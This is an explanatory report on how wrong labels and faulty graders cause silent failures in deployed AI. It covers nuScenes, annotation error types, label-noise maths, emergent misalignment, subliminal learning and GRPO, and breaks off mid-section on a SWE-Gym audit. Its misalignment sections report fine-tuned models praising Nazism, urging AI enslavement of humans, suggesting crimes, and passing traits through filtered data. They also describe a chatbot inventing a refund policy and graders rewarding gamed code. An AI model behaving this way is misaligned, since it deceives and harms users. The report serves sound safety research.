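# Expert Review of Training Data and Labels for Finding Silent Failures in Deployed AI Models

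## Labels, rewards and silent failures

Most AI models learn from examples that come with an answer, such as a diagnosis attached to an X-ray, a person's reply to a question, or a score for a piece of code. In expert review, someone qualified to judge these answers checks them. The check matters most where the answers are consistently wrong, because a model can learn the error, pass its tests, and then repeat the error in use for months without setting off an alarm, which engineers call a silent failure.

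A label is the answer attached to a training or test example, and an annotator is the person or model that assigns it. Annotators follow an annotation guideline, which is a set of written rules for choosing labels.

### From a street scene to a deployed model

nuScenes, a public dataset for self-driving cars, shows the whole route from raw data to a trained model. The company nuTonomy, later Motional, released it in full in 2019, and Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, describe how the team built it. Two electric cars drove through Boston and Singapore with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The team selected 1,000 scenes and took two frames from every second. Imagine one frame in which somebody crosses the road in a wheelchair.

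That frame is the raw item. The guideline listed 23 object classes, including adult, child, construction worker, stroller and wheelchair. For each object, the annotator chose a class, filled in attributes such as pose and visibility, and drew a three-dimensional box. The wheelchair's label is therefore a class name, a few attributes, and seven numbers for the box's position, size and direction. nuTonomy hired an outside firm, Scale AI, which ran several rounds of quality checks but documented none of them publicly. nuTonomy's own staff then rechecked every object, and found several missing annotations by watching each scene as a video with the boxes overlaid.

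Before training, the nuScenes team also reduced the dataset's 23 classes to ten for the object-detection task. A table in the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, shows how. The team merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. It counted construction workers as pedestrians and marked wheelchairs, strollers and "personal mobility" as "void". A model that uses the ten-class version is therefore not trained on wheelchair labels, even when annotators applied them correctly.

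A model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the model produces an output for an example, a formula (the loss) measures how far that output is from the label, and the training program adjusts each number slightly to reduce the loss. The program repeats these steps many times. A detector trained on the ten classes, which don't include wheelchairs, learns to treat a wheelchair as background, like a wall.

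Developers keep some examples out of training to test the model on data it has not seen. For one of its lidar tasks, nuScenes has 28,130 samples for training, 6,019 for validation (comparing versions of the model during development) and 6,008 for the final test. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, advises teams to check performance on held-out data right before they release a model. Our detector could pass that check, because the test uses the same ten classes as training and missing a wheelchair does not lower the score.

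Suppose a company now deploys the detector by installing it in a car. The model's inputs and outputs in real use are called production traffic. Nobody labels this traffic as it arrives, so if the detector overlooks a wheelchair, there is no label to show the mistake. The ten-class list was reasonable for a research benchmark, where scores on very rare classes mean little, but it is dangerous to treat it as a list of what a car has to detect.

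### Example answers and scores

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage needs no annotators, because the text already contains the next word. Training uses people's judgements about good and bad answers only later.

In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a written answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer, word by word. An annotator who picks one of 23 classes can be wrong in 22 ways, but when the label is a whole written answer, it can have several faults at once. The answer might state a false fact, use clumsy phrasing and omit a necessary warning, and the model trains on all of it.

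In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output instead of imitating a written answer. A grader gives the output a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, a set of software tests, a program that compares the final number with a stored solution, or another model. A model grader often still depends on human labels. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which answer people prefer. A grader produces a false negative when it rejects a correct output, such as "1/2" where the stored solution is "0.5", and a false positive when it accepts a wrong one.

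### Four kinds of error

A slip is a wrong label from somebody who knows the right one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who marks the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on the next. Tiredness or distraction can cause this. Slips are mostly random label errors, meaning they follow no pattern a model could learn.

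Gaps in the guidelines can also lead careful annotators to make errors. *Mixed Signals* (2025), which presents a dataset of lidar scans from several vehicles and a roadside unit, reproduces its annotators' instruction sheet. The paper's table of classes groups mopeds with motorcycles, but the sheet groups them with Segways, under "portable personal mobility vehicle". Under the sheet's rules, annotators should both leave unclear objects unlabelled and put them in an "unsure" category, which is missing from its list of categories. The space for edge cases is empty. The annotators may have received clarification by other means. If not, anyone who followed the sheet would have put every moped in the wrong class by the paper's own definition. A model can learn a systematic label error like this because it recurs on the same kind of example.

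A proxy label is an easily recorded quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters. Zinkevich recommends starting with such labels, because a system can log whether a user clicked a link but not whether the user was happy. Even a perfectly accurate log can include clicks that users regret, such as those on misleading headlines.

Suppose a faulty grader checks a sorting program by running it on just three lists. A program that only stores the sorted versions of those three lists, and can't sort anything else, gets full marks. In reinforcement learning, the model may drift towards such outputs because they score well. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that when this happens with a reward model as the grader, the reward curve rises as it should while the answers get worse for users.

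Chew and colleagues have a formula that helps to keep slips apart from errors with a pattern. Write $Y_{ijt}$ for the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ for the true label. Then

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\beta_j$ is the error that comes from the item itself (a blurred image, an ambiguous sentence), $\rho_i$ is the annotator's standing tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. A slip sits in $\sigma_{ijt}$, and it averages out if the same annotator labels the item often enough. More annotators will also shrink the effect of $\rho_i$, provided that their tendencies differ. But $\beta_j$ stays the same however many people look at the item, and a guideline that misleads everybody behaves in the same way. With a proxy label all three error terms can be zero. The trouble is then in $\mu_j$,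 which is the true answer to a different question.

### Eighteen annotation errors in automated driving

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts who buy, produce or use labels. The experts came from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK, and the companies ranged from a carmaker to suppliers that specialise in annotation. The researchers found 64 codes, or recurring themes, in about 50 hours of transcripts. They dropped those that came up three times or fewer and ended with 18 types of error, which they grouped under three established dimensions of data quality. Completeness means that everything necessary is there, accuracy that a label matches reality, and consistency that another annotator or tool would label the same thing in the same way. The conference version,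 *Data Annotation Errors in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2026), lists the same 18 types.

| Dimension | Type of error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attribute omission | Annotators leave out details such as colour or occlusion |
| | Missing feedback loop | Nobody reports recurring mistakes back, so they recur |
| | Privacy and compliance omission | Teams handle privacy rules badly, and sensitive samples drop out |
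| | Edge-case omission | The guideline has no place for a rare case, such as a pedestrian on a scooter |
| | Selection bias | Daylight and good weather dominate the data |
| | Sensor synchronisation issues | Different sensors place one object in different spots |
| Accuracy | Wrong class label | An annotator calls a van a truck |
| | Bounding-box error | The box has the wrong size or position |
| | Granularity mismatch | The level of detail does not suit the task, as with a US class list that had no trams |
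| | Insufficient guidance | The guideline has no clear rule, for instance for poor visibility |
| | Bias-driven error | One subset, such as red cars, gets wrong labels throughout, or annotators approve whatever a tool proposes |
| Consistency | Inter-annotator disagreement | Two people label the same object differently |
| | Ambiguous instructions | A rule allows several readings, such as which pedestrians are "relevant" |
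| | Lack of purpose knowledge | Annotators do not know what the model is for |
| | Misaligned hand-offs | Instructions change or shrink on their way from carmaker to annotator |
| | Limited review and logging | Checks are few and nobody records decisions |
| | Lack of frameworks and standards | Every company follows its own rules |
| | Cross-modality misalignment | A label drawn from one sensor does not fit the data of another |

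Many of these types are faults in the labelling process, such as a missing feedback loop or a bad hand-off, which may or may not produce wrong labels. Some of the types also overlap. The researchers put insufficient guidance under accuracy and ambiguous instructions under consistency, although a vague rule can easily harm both. Practitioners who reviewed the list asked for some types to be merged. The list seems most useful as a checklist for causes. A safety expert at a carmaker also saw it that way, and compared it with the catalogues of failure modes that engineers keep for physical systems.

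The study gives no error rates, since the researchers counted mentions in interviews and did not inspect labels. The most common complaint about accuracy was insufficient guidance, and the most common about consistency was ambiguous instructions, so interviewees complained more about the rules than about careless annotators. A companion paper, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), reports uncertainty over whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, the kind of question that the nuScenes table settles in one line. Longer guidelines are not a simple fix. One interviewee objected that annotators should not have to read 140 pages, and another thought it contradictory to want a guideline both concise and complete.

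The 18 types don't include proxy labels or faulty graders. The interviews were about people and tools that mark objects in sensor data, where the label is at least meant to record the thing that matters.

### What makes a failure silent

Ordinary software often fails loudly. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, calls crashes, error codes and timeouts "loud" failures, which set off alerts. In its "silent" failures, the system returns a success code and passes every health check, but the content of its response is wrong.

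A silent failure is wrong behaviour of a deployed model that triggers no error message, no alarm and no drop in the metrics that somebody tracks. If the wheelchair detector misses wheelchairs and nothing else, the failure is silent, because the program keeps running and the tracked numbers stay the same. If the detector stops producing output, that is a crash. A model can also fail in a way that is neither a crash nor silent. If dirt on the camera lens makes the detector miss a tenth of all cars, the program keeps running, but a team that tracks detections per hour will see the number fall.

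Bajaj separates failures by how they are found. Alerts catch some within minutes, and people discover others within hours or days. Silent failures surface weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist. No component checked the chatbot's claims against the airline's policies. A tribunal later held the airline liable.

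Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. This figure is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because the collection is small, a single researcher compiled it, and the classification scheme makes one class of failure silent by definition. Any such collection also omits incidents that nobody noticed.

Whether a failure is silent depends on what a team measures. Bajaj defines a silent failure as one in which every measurement in use stays within its normal range. Sometimes a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it. In other cases, no signal available to the system could reveal the fault, so somebody has to bring in outside knowledge, for example by comparing outputs with reality.

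Stale data and bugs in training code can cause silent failures, as can wrong labels and rewards. Zinkevich recalls a data table used by Google's app store, Play, that went six months without an update. The model adjusted and kept working, but refreshing the table alone raised the rate of app installations by 2%. Bajaj reports that a bug in TRL, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, corrupted the training updates while the loss went down normally. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification.

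### Who counts as an expert

In label review, an expert is anyone who can judge whether the label is right. Chew and colleagues describe two annotators who each assess twice the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical knowledge marks it true both times, and the one without marks it false both times. Asking the second annotator again would not help, but a clinician could settle the question at once. For the grader that tests sorting on three lists, the expert is a programmer. For the moped, the expert is whoever wrote the guideline, because knowledge of mopeds doesn't reveal which class that person intended.

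This sense of "expert" is narrower than the industry's. Fong and colleagues credit the quality of nuScenes partly to "expert annotators", meaning people skilled at annotation itself. Such annotators may draw accurate boxes without knowing whether a wheelchair should count as a pedestrian. Domain experts are also hard to hire. One interviewee in *RE for AI in Practice* said that annotation pays too little to attract them.

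Some tasks have no single right answer. Chew and colleagues allow that when annotators judge whether a remark is hateful, for example, each may have a different true label. A reviewer can still check whether a label follows the guideline, though this is a more limited check than judging whether the label is true.

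## How wrong labels change a model trained on examples

A training set can contain many wrong labels and still produce a good classifier if the errors are random and equally common in every class. Far fewer errors can ruin a model's performance on one kind of example if they are all in the labels for that kind.

### Random and one-sided errors

Take a model that looks at photographs of moles and decides which ones are cancerous. Let $p$ be the true probability of cancer for moles of a certain appearance, and suppose that annotators flip each label with probability $r$, whichever class the mole belongs to. A photograph can get the label "cancer" because the mole is cancerous and the annotator is right, or because it is harmless and the annotator is wrong. The probability of that label is therefore

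$$\tilde p = (1-r)p + r(1-p) = (1-2r)p + r$$

If $p$ is one half, so is $\tilde p$. As long as $r$ is below one half, $\tilde p$ rises with $p$, so it crosses one half exactly where $p$ does. A model that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly and called every mole above one half cancerous would make the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels.

Random errors do change the model's probabilities. At $r = 0.2$, a mole with a 95% chance of cancer gets an output of 77%, and one with a 1% chance gets about 21%. A clinic that refers every patient above 10% would refer everyone, because no output can fall below 20%. Random errors also make each label less informative. For borderline moles, a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many labels to find out whether the chance of cancer is above or below one half, or about 2.8 times as many at $r = 0.2$.

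Now suppose that annotators never call a harmless mole cancerous but miss 30% of the cancers. Then $\tilde p = 0.7p$, which reaches one half only when $p$ is $0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71. Of 1,000 moles whose appearance gives them a 60% chance of cancer, 600 are cancerous, but the annotators mark only 420, so "harmless" is the more common label and the model learns to predict it. The model misses all 600 cancers, whereas a model trained on correct labels would flag all 1,000 moles.

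| Share of cancers that annotators label harmless | True probability at which the model starts to say "cancer" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

If annotators miss a share $a$ of the positives and wrongly mark a share $b$ of the negatives, the threshold moves to $(0.5-b)/(1-a-b)$, which is one half only when $a = b$. A team that knows both rates can correct for this without relabelling anything. In the 30% example, it would call a mole cancerous whenever the model's output exceeds 0.35. But the team can't work out the rates from the noisy labels alone.

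### Errors on one kind of example

These calculations assume class-conditional noise. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) defines this as label noise that may depend on the true class but on nothing else about the input. For this to hold, an annotator would have to be as likely to miss a large, ragged melanoma as a small, faint one.

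People tend to make more labeling errors on hard examples than on easy ones. Chew and colleagues tested their error model on 500 pairs of sentences, where four annotators each had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for the rest. The exact factor is doubtful because the researchers identified the ambiguous pairs partly from the annotation patterns, but hard items very likely do get more wrong labels.

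Suppose that a guideline leads annotators to label every melanoma under a fingernail as a bruise, and that such cases make up 2% of all cancers. If these errors were spread evenly across all cancers, the threshold would move from 0.50 to 0.51, a negligible change. But the errors are all under the nail, so $\tilde p$ is zero there however obvious the cancer looks. A model trained on these labels would learn to call all dark patches under nails harmless. Collecting more data under the same guideline would only make the model more confident, since the new data would also contain no correctly labelled melanomas under nails.

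The model can learn this error because a nail is visible in the photograph. If the annotators had instead missed the cancers of patients whose surnames begin with K, nothing in the images would distinguish those cases, and the wrong labels would act as one-sided random noise. A reviewer who finds a cluster of wrong labels should therefore check whether anything in the input sets the cluster apart.

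### Memorising single labels

Besides learning how often each label occurs among similar examples, a large neural network can memorize the label of a single example. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, by replacing every training label with a random one, which left no pattern to learn. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, still reached 100% accuracy on the training labels. On test images it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing, while the same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network matched 95.2% of a million random labels.

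When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted every label, and test errors rose steadily with the share of random labels. The result undermined several standard explanations of why networks work on new data, since these relied on limits to what a network can fit. It also means that perfect accuracy on the training set is no evidence that the labels are right.

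Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that networks can learn even when wrong labels far outnumber correct ones. They kept a set of correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for every clean one, and a convolutional network (a design suited to images) still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, against about ten for each wrong digit, and this slight lead was enough for the network to learn from. With ten random labels per clean one, a network scored 85% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with five per clean label, the right category was among the network's top five predictions 70% of the time.

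A difference in method helps reconcile the two papers. Zhang and colleagues overwrote correct labels, so the number of correct examples fell as the noise rose, whereas Rolnick and colleagues held that number fixed. The number of correct examples matters a lot. Rolnick and colleagues' network needed 2,000 clean digits to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one, and 10,000 with 50.

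Rolnick and colleagues also tested biased noise, in which one wrong digit came up more often than the others. Accuracy held until that digit was almost as common in the labels as the right one. This result is less reassuring for moles, which are ambiguous more often than handwritten digits. Hardly any digits fall between 0.50 and 0.71, where a shifted threshold does harm. The wrong label in these experiments also depended only on the digit's class and never on how the image looked, so nothing like the fingernail error could occur.

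### Pattern first, exceptions later

More recently, Baygorrea and Gomes trained simple networks on MNIST with some labels deliberately wrong. After each pass through the data, they measured how many of the mislabelled images the network classified as the true digit and how many as the digit given by the wrong label. They describe a common pattern in which a network first learns the structure most examples share and only later fits more and more of the wrong labels.

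*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes the same order in language models that learn addition. One training item gave the sum of 3012 and 2473 as 7143. By step 4,000 the models answered nearly all the mislabelled items correctly (here, 5485), although the training data never included the correct sums for those items. Then they memorised the wrong sums. At the end they could still add new numbers almost perfectly, so they had learned the wrong labels as isolated exceptions.

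The network probably learns in this order because an adjustment that helps with thousands of correctly labelled sevens reduces the loss far more than one that helps with a single mislabelled image. Once the network fits the sevens, the mislabelled images account for most of the remaining loss, and the network starts to fit them too. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a mathematical account of these two stages.

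Networks often fit clean labels before they memorise wrong ones, so developers sometimes stop training before the network memorises much. This order doesn't always hold. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks memorised wrong labels faster than they fitted clean ones, starting from the first passes. The networks used full-batch training, which computes each adjustment from the whole training set instead of a small random part. In that setting, a wrong label can affect the adjustments more than a clean one does.

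Early stopping would not help with the fingernail error. A rule such as "dark patch under a nail means harmless" is a common pattern, so a network can pick it up early in training, along with the correct patterns. Baygorrea and Gomes tested an extreme case of a learnable error by labeling every training image with a wrong digit, chosen at random from the other nine. The network learned to avoid the true digit, and its test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

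### Wrong answers that change behaviour elsewhere

A classifier that learns the wrong label for nails will make mistakes about nails. When developers fine-tune a language model on wrong answers in one subject, its behaviour can also get worse in subjects the data didn't cover. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means that the model's answers promote harm, crime or control over people.

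*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that started this research, first released in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no comment about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or recommended that AIs enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. When they used the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate was about 50%.

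Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user's request openly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content. A security engineer who looked only at the code would give both insecure datasets the same verdict, although only one is harmful, so the reviewer has to read the request together with the answer.

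*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, soon showed that the effect also occurs outside code. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and produced a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer, but not on the correct ones. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money when asked for ways to make money quickly. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning also produced the effect.

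Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The difference may be partly an artefact of the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong answers tended to give absurd replies, which were counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Even so, a reviewer who skims the data would probably miss many of the harmful examples. Any reader would catch an obviously wrong answer such as advice never to see a doctor, but the subtle ones contained more technical detail, and it would often take a specialist to see the error.

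Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to investigate why training on bad car advice can lead a model to recommend bank robbery. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on text by morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, the bad behaviour declined. Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many sorts of character from its original training text. Some of these characters are likely to give bad advice, so making them more prominent is an easy way for training to reduce the loss, but the model then also adopts the rest of their behaviour.

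The steering experiments are good evidence that this feature matters, but they don't settle why training changes the model's behaviour broadly when a narrow change would fit the examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing explanations are based on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can test them against one another. The outcome also depends on the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

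### How much wrong data it takes

Few developers would fine-tune a model only on wrong answers, so the share of wrong answers matters. Wang and colleagues varied that share while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice, and once 75% were wrong for code. Careless slips are unlikely to make a quarter of the answers wrong. A misread guideline, or a faulty model that wrote part of the dataset, could more plausibly do so.

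These figures are not safe limits. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the behavioural test still gave a score of zero. The result of such a test also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary, well-behaved chat examples. On the usual questions, at most 0.4% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the researchers added a system prompt about coding (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) to the same questions, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with just 20% insecure code.

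The clean examples had mostly confined the problem to contexts that resembled the bad data, but had not removed it. Betley and colleagues similarly found that asking their models to format answers as code raised the rate of misaligned replies. A team that knows part of its training data was wrong should therefore test the model with prompts in the style of that part, as well as with general questions.

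All of this data was harmful, since insecure code and bad medical advice can hurt people. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers that are merely false have the same effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A trivia answer at the mildest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the most extreme level had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. With the arithmetic data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme.

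The researchers relate this to what the model already "believes", which they measure partly by the probability it assigns to an answer in a multiple-choice question. The lower the probability the original model assigned to the training answers, the more misaligned it became. They then ran a more realistic test, changing a single fact about a recent event, as a company might when it updates a model. They taught each false fact with two datasets. One came from instructions to assert the fact and never admit that it was false, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This suggests that the harm comes from training a model to state things that still conflict with what else it has learned.

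If so, a correct label could also cause problems, because when the world changes, the new fact contradicts the model's older training just as a false one would. The study used invented outcomes, so it doesn't show that true updates cause damage, but the possibility is worth testing.

The results are fairly encouraging for ordinary annotation errors. Slightly wrong sums, which look more like a real annotator's mistakes than nonsensical ones do, did little harm even when they made up the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues found subtle errors more harmful than obvious ones, which seems to contradict this result. But their subtle answers were still bad advice on matters such as health and money, and harmful content may affect a model differently from harmless falsehoods.

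Automatic screening missed almost all of the false facts. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%. Both caught between 76% and 99% of overtly bad medical and financial advice. A harm filter doesn't check whether facts are true, but a person who knows the subject would notice that these are false.

Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment in many models, from half a billion parameters upwards, so there is little doubt that the effect is real. Its relevance to human annotation is much less certain. Nearly all the experiments used answers that another language model wrote on request. When Wang and colleagues trained models on wrong answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was also somewhat incoherent or the original model was already slightly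 misaligned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only Qwen and Gemma models, and fine-tuned them only with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on.

The effect also seems easy to reverse, at least in its simplest form. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers from about 15% to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. They recommend that developers take the most care in checking data used near the end of training. However, a good score on general questions is not enough to declare a model repaired, given the hidden misalignment that appeared under a coding prompt.

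### Traits passed on through correct data

In all of these cases, a sufficiently expert reader could in principle find something wrong with the examples. One known effect is an exception. Developers often train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is called distillation. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that the student can pick up a trait of the teacher from data with no visible connection to that trait. They call this subliminal learning.

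In their main experiment, the researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

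Misalignment can pass from a teacher model to a student through number lists, just as a harmless love of owls can. Cloud and colleagues took a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and had it produce number lists. They removed any list that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

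The next version is closer to what companies do. The same misaligned teacher solved school mathematics problems and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers kept only solutions with the correct answer, and a second model removed any that hinted at bad intent. Together, these filters removed 56% of the teacher's output. About 8% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, and some recommended murder. Someone checking the mathematics in the training set would have found no wrong answers.

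The effect occurs only when the student and teacher start from the same base model, or from models that behave almost identically. Preferences did not transfer reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B in either direction, but they did transfer in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. Even between identical models, preferences for some animals do not transfer, and nobody knows why.

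Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains the condition. For a squared-error loss, the argument is short. Let both models start from the weights $\theta_0$, and suppose that the teacher acquires its trait by moving a small distance $\Delta$ from there. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the starting model's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs moves its own weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

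$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait, and it moves towards it except in the special case where $J\Delta$ is zero. The inputs appear only in $J$. They can be numbers, code or random noise, and need have nothing to do with owls. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to $\Delta$, and the argument breaks down. The theorem covers a single tiny step, so it shows why a trait can pass to the student but not how strongly it will after thousands of steps.

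Researchers still disagree about how strong this effect is in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties it to LoRA, a particular fine-tuning method. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check this explanation on the GPT models, where the effect is most reliable. The theorem does not depend on LoRA, but the size of the effect may. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often acquired a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one, so a test for the original trait alone could miss the change.

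Cloud and colleagues tried to find the trait in the data by reading the most frequent outputs, asking a language model to judge the examples, and placing examples in a model's prompt to see whether its preferences would change. None of these methods reliably found it. An expert can and should still confirm that each answer is correct, but this kind of data can be correct and still cause harm.

A reviewer therefore also needs to know which model wrote the data, which base model it started from, and whether anyone had found it to misbehave. The condition on base models suggests generating training data with a model from a different family as a precaution. Recording which model selected the data also helps, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that introduces a teacher's bias without any text from the teacher, by picking the existing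 examples that best agree with it. A team with access to the student's weights can examine those instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified acquired traits from the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, without using the training data.

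## How wrong rewards change a model trained by reinforcement learning

A faulty grader can reinforce anything the model happens to produce, whereas a wrong example answer teaches it one particular mistake. The damage from grader errors ranges from almost none to a ruined model.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of the research on this subject uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of it. The model writes several answers to the same task, which form a group, and the grader gives each answer a reward. The training program then compares each reward with the rest of the group. It makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The result of the comparison is called the advantage:

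$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose a coding model writes eight patches for a reported bug, and four of them fix it. One test calls the repaired function by a name that isn't in the bug report, and only two of the four correct patches happen to use that name. Two patches therefore get a reward of 1 and six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.43.

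| Patches | Number | Advantage with fair tests | Advantage with the faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the unstated name | 2 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Correct, with another name | 2 | +1.00 | -0.58 |
| Wrong | 4 | -1.00 | -0.58 |

Training now discourages two correct patches as much as the four wrong ones. It also reinforces the two patches that passed more than fair tests would, because a reward counts for more when it is rare in its group. If the tests accept only one patch in eight, that patch gets +2.65, whether or not it is correct. A wrong patch that passes the tests on a hard task can therefore have a large effect on the model.

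If all eight rewards are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens whether every patch passes or every patch fails. A test that no reasonable patch can satisfy wastes computing time, but it doesn't teach the model anything wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, notes that some training methods discard groups with equal rewards. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by $\sigma$, which would make the advantages in the example +0.75 and -0.25 without changing their signs.

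### The SWE-Gym audit

SWE-Gym is a public collection of 2,438 programming tasks taken from GitHub. Each task includes a project's code, a bug report or request (the "issue"), and the tests that the project's developers added with their own fix. A model sees the issue but not the tests. Collections of this kind accept a task if the developers' fix passes the tests and the original code fails them. This check shows that at least one fix can earn the reward, but other correct fixes may still fail the tests.

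*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an audit of SWE-Gym. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared every assertion (a single check inside a test) with the issue to be fixed. If either model flagged an assertion as unfair, both wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix on that point, and ran the tests on them. A task counted as faulty only if one of these fixes failed the task's tests and the model that wrote the fix considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. When the two models disagreed, they reviewed each other's fixes and debated the case.

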